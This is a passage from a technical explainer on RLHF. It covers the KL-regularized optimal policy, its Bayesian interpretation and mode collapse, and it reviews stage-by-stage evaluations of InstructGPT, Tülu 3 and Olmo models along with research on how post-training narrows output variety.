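where E[exp(r/β) | s, t] is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that the reference model would write after s and t. In other words, each token's old probability is multiplied by the average exponentiated reward of the answers that can follow it, and then all the tokens' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, state this result for language models and trace it to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

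In this example, β = 0.5 and the first token is either A or B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Answers that start with A are good 20% of the time, and answers that start with B are always good. The reward r is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, so exp(r/β) is 7.39 or 1, respectively.

- For A, the average is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.28, and the weight is 0.9 × 2.28 = 2.05.
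- For B, the average is 7.39, and the weight is 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74.

B's new probability is 0.74 / 2.79, or about 0.26. A is still the more likely first token, but the probabilities of later tokens change too. After A, the chance of a good ending rises from 20% to 65%. Across both first tokens, it rises from 28% to 74%, mostly because of better continuations of A.

After the feedback stage, a token's probability reflects how the answer is likely to end as well as how similar text tends to continue. B's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.26 only because of what tends to follow it.

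The multiplier must be the average of the exponentiated rewards, not the exponential of the average reward. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods for using the reference model's average reward as a guide. In the example, the average reward is 0.2 after A and 1 after B. With β lowered to 0.1, a multiplier based on those averages would raise B's probability above 0.99, while the correct multiplier gives 0.36. Starting with A is almost as good as starting with B if the tuned model then reliably finishes well, and the reference model's average reward doesn't reflect this.

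Their own method applies the formula while the large model generates text. A small model learns to predict the final reward from the text so far, and the program uses these predictions to adjust the large model's token probabilities. In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters guided one with 70 billion, whose parameters did not change. The ideal result of the feedback stage can thus be described as an adjustment to an unchanged reference model, and sometimes approximated by making that adjustment.

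Scores for whole answers can in principle be converted into next-token probabilities without losing information. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* proves a one-to-one correspondence between models that score whole sequences and models that predict one token at a time. A next-token predictor can therefore represent preferences about how an answer ends, if it can learn the right probabilities.

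### Feedback as a Bayesian update

Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, and any probability on a less-than-best answer lowers it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the optimum is a model that gives the same top-scoring answer every time. In the three-answer example, it would write the third answer 100% of the time. If several answers tie for the best score, all the probability goes to them, and every split between them gives the same average reward.

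They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task such as translation, where people might want only the single best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because combining several sampled answers can often give better output than taking the most likely one.

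*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. Maximizing average reward pushes the model toward a single outcome, and the KL penalty only opposes that push. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

Korbak and colleagues argue that, with the penalty, the feedback stage amounts to a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule revises a belief in light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescaling. Here the reference model gives the prior probabilities, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

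They illustrate this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes two replies equally often, and a reader has a 90% chance of finding the first inoffensive and a 30% chance of finding the second inoffensive. With β = 1, the ideal model writes the first reply 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. These are the reference model's probabilities given that the reader found the reply inoffensive. A program could get the same result without training by drawing replies from the reference model and discarding those the reader found offensive.

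The comparison to a Bayesian update is less natural at the values of β that developers use. Dividing the reward by β is the same as raising exp(r) to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the model behaves as if two independent readers had both accepted the reply, and the split becomes 90% to 10%. InstructGPT's setting of 0.02 would correspond to 50 independent readers all accepting it. The calculation is still a Bayesian update, but it counts one reward model's score as far stronger evidence than it is.

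Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that language models degenerate when trained by reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. This supports their view for the early systems they discuss, but it is less convincing for recent models, because several developers now get usable results without the penalty.

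They also concede that their account gives little help in choosing β and doesn't yet explain why average reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π\* does produce this relationship in one simple case. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in average reward at each β is σ times the square root of twice the divergence.

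### How small differences in reward become large ones

Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. This leaves a simple rule, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to work out when the ideal model gives varied answers:

log[π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x)] = log[π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β.

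The first term on the right is the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the reference model, and the second is the difference between their rewards, divided by β. The answers are equally likely under the trained model when the terms cancel. In the three-answer example, the third answer is more likely than the first when β is below 0.76.

When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their relative probability after training depends only on their rewards, and a weak penalty greatly magnifies any difference in reward. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that an ideal model trained this way has almost no variety in its answers, however good the data and the algorithm.

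In InstructGPT's reward model, a gap of 0.1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer. With β = 1, the ideal model would favor that answer in the same proportion, 52.5 to 47.5. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, it would write that answer 148 times as often as the other. At that β, a gap of 1, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance, would leave the lower-scoring answer with practically no probability. A small β amplifies errors in the reward model's scores just as much.

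If two answers earn the same reward, the reward term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. This is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets 1. If the reference model uses one correct method ten times as often as another, so does the ideal model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but no value of β changes the ratio between the two correct methods.

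GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. The formula predicts that an initial preference for 1 will persist, but not that 2 will disappear. Unless the original model already favored 1 extremely strongly, the training process itself must have caused some of the drop in 2's probability.

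They then adjusted the rewards so that the two terms in the rule cancel for all good answers. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives earns a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than a common correct answer. With this change, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. The ideal model's lack of variety therefore comes from the developers' choice of rewards and penalty, which they can change.

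Researchers often blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence instead. Lambert, for example, describes reinforcement learning as "mode-seeking", meaning it concentrates on a few high-reward kinds of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible enough model can match π\*, so its variety depends mainly on how varied π\* is. Both points can hold in practice, because real models are flexible but rarely match the target exactly.

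### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula becomes especially simple. If the reference model is right with probability a, the ideal model is right with probability

a exp(1/β) / [a exp(1/β) + 1 − a].

Dymetman uses this to show that β means little by itself. A model that starts out right 10% of the time needs a β of 0.23 to be right 90% of the time, while one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

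As β approaches zero, the ideal model approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and the KL divergence never exceeds −log a, which is 2.30 if the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time. When β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and a model that always repeats a single correct answer scores just as well on the objective.

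A model that cannot represent the ideal probabilities may end up far from them. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't use the first token to make the ends match. With β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the ideal model would have spread its probability over all nine correct sequences.

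The same kind of model could have matched the ideal much more closely, but with a weak penalty, the objective rewarded a high success rate more than a close match. A more flexible version of the toy model could represent the ideal exactly, but it also collapsed when the penalty was weak, because the early steps of training pushed it toward a few correct sequences. Large language models are far more flexible than the toy model, so the experiment shows a possible cause of collapse but not how often it occurs.

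### Where the formula stops applying

The formula describes the change from the reference model, which is usually not the base model. InstructGPT's reference model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 includes the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and the feedback stage. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on pretraining text, which changed the objective, so even perfect training would not have led exactly to π\*.

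Under the formula, any answer with a nonzero reference probability can become common if its reward is high enough. At InstructGPT's β, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another would need only 0.28 more reward to become equally likely. In practice, the model learns from the answers it samples, and OpenAI sampled about eight for each prompt. The model would almost never sample a one-in-a-million answer during training, although it could still become more likely to give that answer by learning from similar, more common ones. For rare answers, the number of samples can limit the change more than the penalty does.

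Zhou and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training stays far from the ideal. The model must find a path through a star-shaped network, from the center to a given end point. Next-token prediction trains it to pick the first step at random and then follow that branch, so with five branches it is right 20% of the time. According to the formula, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty should make the correct first step nearly certain. But REINFORCE and RPO, two standard methods that update the model's own parameters, did no better than random choice. Guiding the model with predicted rewards brought it close to perfect accuracy.

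The penalty can also be implemented incorrectly. A program can't compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from sampled answers. InstructGPT subtracted the estimate from the reward, which gives the right updates on average. Many newer systems follow GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, and add a different estimate directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this newer approach doesn't optimize the stated objective.

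In another version, the penalty's effect on the parameters averages out to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model. The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using different versions of the penalty. The mathematically correct version gave better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Two of the three incorrect versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse, while the third, which GRPO usually uses, stayed stable.

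The token-level formula assumes that the model writes everything after the prompt. If a search engine returns results or a user replies partway through, the model can't change the probability of that outside text. The best policy then depends on how the search engine or user responds, as well as on which texts score well. A discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, raises outside text as a limit of the Bayesian reading.

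Many current systems use no KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipe for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty when they trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer's command line. The penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert explains the trend by arguing that automatic checks are much harder to exploit than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary.

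Without the penalty, π\* no longer describes the target, but the starting model still influences the result. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), cited by Lambert, found that among the many ways to do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the original model in KL divergence, because the model trains on its own answers. Supervised training on answers from other sources has no such tendency, and it moved models further for the same gain on the new task.

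## Which improvements in the answers came from human feedback?

OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT was the first broad test of this question. Ouyang and colleagues had several models answer prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, then asked contractors which answers they preferred. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

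The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-3 because customers had written these prompts as plain instructions for early versions of InstructGPT. So two researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text with examples that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% against GPT-3 with this text. The researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these prompts.

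### How much each step added

Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 did worst, and that careful prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each brought a significant further improvement.

After reinforcement learning, the last training step, InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time. The effect of the step before it, training on contractors' example answers, can only be estimated indirectly. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and contractors rated the result about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt. The FLAN model beat the supervised model only 30% of the time, so training on the example answers probably helped about as much as reinforcement learning.

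These win rates are rough guides, because they aren't consistent with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which places all the models on a single scale, combining the 70% and 73% win rates should give InstructGPT about 87% against prompted GPT-3, not the measured 71%. The supervised model in these comparisons was also trained for 16 passes through the example answers, whereas reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

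OpenAI's announcement gives four more measures by stage:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up content | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Toxicity score when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

Most of the gain in suitability and nearly all of the drop in toxicity had already appeared in the supervised model. The first row shows how often each model made things up in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21% instead of 17%. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 but at least twice as often as the supervised model, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the improvement over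 GPT-3.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, shows the opposite pattern: all of the gain came after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers' automatic grading showed an even larger gain for the biggest models, from 27% to 69%, but two of the test's creators pointed out that this grading overstated the gains. When humans graded the answers, the researchers described the improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant.

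Later models did not reliably become more accurate. In 2024, Lin, Gao and colleagues found that the usual supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often made models state more false facts, and that both steps contributed. One cause was training models on facts they did not already know, which encourages them to invent others. OpenAI measured the supervised model's low rate of made-up content on tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, so the two results are compatible.

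Participants in an Alignment Forum discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about how much reinforcement learning had mattered commercially. One wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well", and another replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the supervised model is evidence against the first claim, at least for raters' preferences. The second claim is incomplete because ChatGPT also had supervised fine-tuning and a newer starting model.

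### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue sentences from a public collection and scored the continuations with an automatic tool. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models had similar average toxicity scores, 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. InstructGPT had become better at following both kinds of instructions rather than less toxic in general.

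The supervised model's continuations were the least toxic according to human raters, but they fit the prompts worst and were the least liked. The researchers suspect that the model often wrote very short or degenerate text.

The bias tests use pairs of sentences, such as two that differ only in whether a mechanic says "he" or "she" has finished a repair. The researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, using an entropy score that equals 1 for an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735 on the gender test and InstructGPT scored 0.737. On a broader test of stereotypes, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT's split was less even than GPT-3's on both tests. A low score may only mean that the model is more certain of its choice, since the score doesn't depend on which sentence is the stereotyped one.

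### Did raters simply favor a model trained to please them?

The contractors who judged InstructGPT were largely the people whose rankings had trained it, so their judgments might have reflected their own tastes. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The reward models' success, described earlier, in predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on also suggests that the preference was not specific to the first group.

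OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled data for InstructGPT's reward model. For the final evaluation, it also changed the instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers.

Contractors in the first group agreed on 73% of comparisons, and those in the second on 77%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half. If each contractor in the first group had the same chance of making the majority's choice on every comparison, that chance would have to be about 84% to produce 73% agreement. A model whose answers were always better would then win only about 84% of the time. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is therefore close to the most one could expect from raters who disagree this often, although comparisons with GPT-3 were probably easier than those used to measure agreement.

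The second group's preferences rule out the explanation that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of about 40 people, but not that it had learned tastes both groups shared. Both groups came from the same hiring platforms, and neither was made up of the customers who had written the prompts. In a survey of the original contractors, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors also had to guess what the customer wanted, and could prefer an answer the customer would have found useless or wrong.

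### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of performance on other tasks an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models. The table gives scores for the largest models on four public tests, with worked examples in the prompt. The fourth column is for reinforcement learning alone, and the last is for InstructGPT, which also trained on pretraining text during that stage.

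| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's score by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining text reversed all of the SQuADv2 loss and most of the translation loss, and InstructGPT ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The contractors' preferences hardly changed, so the added text did not make the model noticeably less helpful.

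The recovery was weaker when the prompt had no worked examples: GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. In this setting, the loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the pretraining text did little to reverse it.

The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even with the penalty coefficient β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably. Contractors' ratings were poor with β at 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

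### Stage-by-stage scores in Tülu 3

Developers of open models now often release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, which makes it easier to see what each stage changed. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For DPO, they had the supervised model and other models answer the same prompts and had AI raters judge the answers, which gave 354,192 comparisons. The DPO stage therefore shows the effect of preference training but not of human feedback in the strict sense.

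Each cell below gives the scores after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order:

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
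| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

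The averages include a few tests not listed here. The 405-billion-parameter model's average covers a slightly different set of tests, so comparing training stages is safer than comparing model sizes.

Preference training had by far its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where scores rose by 19 to 23 points. An AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's, and the score is corrected for length. The objection to InstructGPT's raters also applies here, since a model trained on AI preferences did better with an AI judge. Mathematics scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, and they also rose substantially at the two smaller sizes, but at 405 billion parameters DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points.

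Factual recall stayed level or fell slightly, and safety scores fell by 2 to 6 points after DPO at every model size. These losses from preference training, a form of alignment tax, were small compared with the gains in chat.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions when a program could check that they had done so. Its clearest gains were in those areas, including 7.4 points on MATH for the largest model. For the smaller models, DPO had already raised MATH scores far more than this stage did.

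Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Lambert and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning with different random seeds, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. DPO improved on the best of these runs, which they kept, by 3.6 points, more than the 2.6-point spread between runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the last stage added 0.4 points, only slightly more than the 0.3-point spread between supervised runs.

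To see what supervised fine-tuning contributed, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model without parts of the fine-tuning data. Without the safety examples, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Without the mathematics examples, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Leaving out a set of computer-generated exercises in mathematics, programming and exact instructions cut the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. The model therefore learned much of its ability to refuse harmful requests and follow detailed instructions from example answers, before any preference training.

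Benchmarks don't measure everything users notice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares answers from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 before and after preference training to illustrate "chattiness", its word for longer answers with more lists, formatting and emojis. It argues that making models more fun to use is a real benefit, regardless of benchmark scores.

### Preference training in newer open models

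The same three stages appear in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards consistently improved the model's scores. For the preference stage, *Olmo 3* uses delta learning, in which the preferred answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to compare them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for a model with 16 billion parameters, whose developers have released versions from every major training stage.

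The order of post-training stages now varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists the released stages of several open models. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A stage's effect on the scores may depend on what came before it, so Tülu 3's gains may not carry over to these models.

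*What Broke & Why* says preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". Tülu 3's chat scores support the claim about taste. The claim about correctness is too strong for Tülu 3's smaller models, which gained 9 to 10 points on MATH from preference tuning alone, but it fits the largest model.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that divides the work similarly. After supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, programming and following instructions, and then three stages of training with tools. RLHF is the last of the eight stages and is used to improve open-ended answers that no program can check.

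## Why are a chat model's answers less varied than its base model's?

A chat model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), all five requests produced the joke that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model puts most of its probability on a few similar answers. Under the formula for ideal feedback training, variety can rise or fall depending on the rewards and the penalty, so only measurements can show what happens in real models.

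### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all the tokens in an answer and take the exponential:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token).

If the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, the branching factor is 2. A 90–10 split counts as only 1.4 choices, because the second token seldom comes up. Suppose a two-token answer can begin with any of eight equally likely tokens, each with only one possible successor. The entropy is log 8, or 2.08, at the first step and 0 at the second. The average is 1.04, so the branching factor is e^1.04, or 2.83. A tree that split into 2.83 branches at both steps would have 2.83 × 2.83 = 8 endings, as many as there are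 possible answers.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks such as exam questions, news articles and stories. The chat models' branching factor, the effective number of choices for each next token, was typically lower by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of an answer it could fall much further, for example from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that would cut the number of different openings from about 250,000 to about 2.5.

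Post-training had a larger effect on the branching factor than model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) or prompt complexity. But the chat models had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop in branching factor came from human feedback.

Because a chat model's answers vary less, sampling settings affect its accuracy less. On science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.5% with cautious settings and 75.9% with the loosest ones, while the base model's score fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. The gap between the two models' losses was smaller at 8 billion parameters, where the chat model lost a fifth of its score and the base model lost almost a third.

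The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and chat models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. The gradual decline therefore seems to come from the model continuing its own writing, while post-training determines how low the branching factor starts.

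### Narrowing a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training makes answers less varied largely by changing how they begin. Their example is "Sure", a typical first word for an assistant. If text that opens this way usually continues predictably, a model that starts with "Sure" has fewer plausible ways to continue the answer.

In one test of this idea, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly, although its parameters had not changed.

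This is good evidence that base models already contain the narrow, assistant-like continuations and that a short opening can lead into them. It is weaker evidence about how post-training works, because the chat model supplied text where the base model was least certain, which may itself have removed some of the uncertainty. Post-training could also change later parts of an answer in ways that an opening alone doesn't.

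### Which stage removes the variety?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues attributed the loss of variety to the reinforcement learning stage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with PPO and a reward model based on human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the supervised model and 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference.

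Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model had drifted toward one style whatever the post was about. The reward model alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward, variety across posts was at least as high as before on the measures of wording and meaning.

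Strengthening the KL penalty did not help. It reduced variety further and made the summaries worse.

The study leaves two large gaps. It compared the RLHF model with the supervised model but not with the base model, so it could not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, which are closer to a chat model, the researchers saw no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on longer answers.

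In comparisons that include the base model, the largest loss of variety often occurs during supervised fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Yang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor in story writing by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In another set of openly released models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either PPO or DPO then lowered it to 2.17.

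Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Three versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed stage-by-stage comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarizing, mathematics, programming and story writing. They sampled 16 answers for each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

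Olmo 3 has three lines of models that start from the same base. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning or DPO first. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
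|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones on average, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models amounted to about 1.8. The wording was at least as varied as before, so the models were expressing the same content in different words.

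RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety, even without a KL penalty. But the RL-Zero models may have stayed varied partly because training changed them so little. On GSM8K, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

### Why the data may matter more than the method

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, but with different data. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next-token training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, so if two similar models answer in similar ways, a model trained on their answers will too.

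The Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model, not the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset had already removed 62% of the Think model's variety. Fine-tuning it again on about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources restored some of that variety, reducing the loss to 38%.

The data may also explain why DPO removed so much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little variety left for DPO to remove after its supervised stage, while Instruct still had some.

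However, no experiment changed only the data. Instruct differed from Think in its sources, but also in its starting point and in having no reasoning text. Both lines also ended with about a third of the base model's variety. The data may therefore affect when a model loses its variety more than how much it loses in the end.

Preference training caused the losses of 4% and 23%, but human raters' tastes played at most a small part in them. The preference data came mainly from models, through delta learning and, for Instruct, extra pairs that a GPT model had judged.

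### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause that does involve human judgment. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If raters favor familiar text for these reasons, a reward model will learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

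r(x, y) = true quality + α log π₀(y|x) + noise,

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that a base model gives the answer and α is the strength of the bias.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

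The test shows that raters favor typical text, but familiarity may not be the only reason. Of two equally correct answers, the more likely one may also be clearer or better organized, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

When several answers are equally good, this bias determines which ones the model favors. Under the formula for the ideal model, it raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1, much as a low temperature does. The effect is weaker for longer answers, because the test used the average log probability per token while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and an α of 0.57, the power would be about 2.4 for a 20-token joke, comparable to a temperature of 0.4. For a 100-token answer, it would be about 1.3, comparable to a temperature of 0.8. This bias could therefore make a model repeat its most likely joke much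 more often, but it would make longer answers only moderately less varied.

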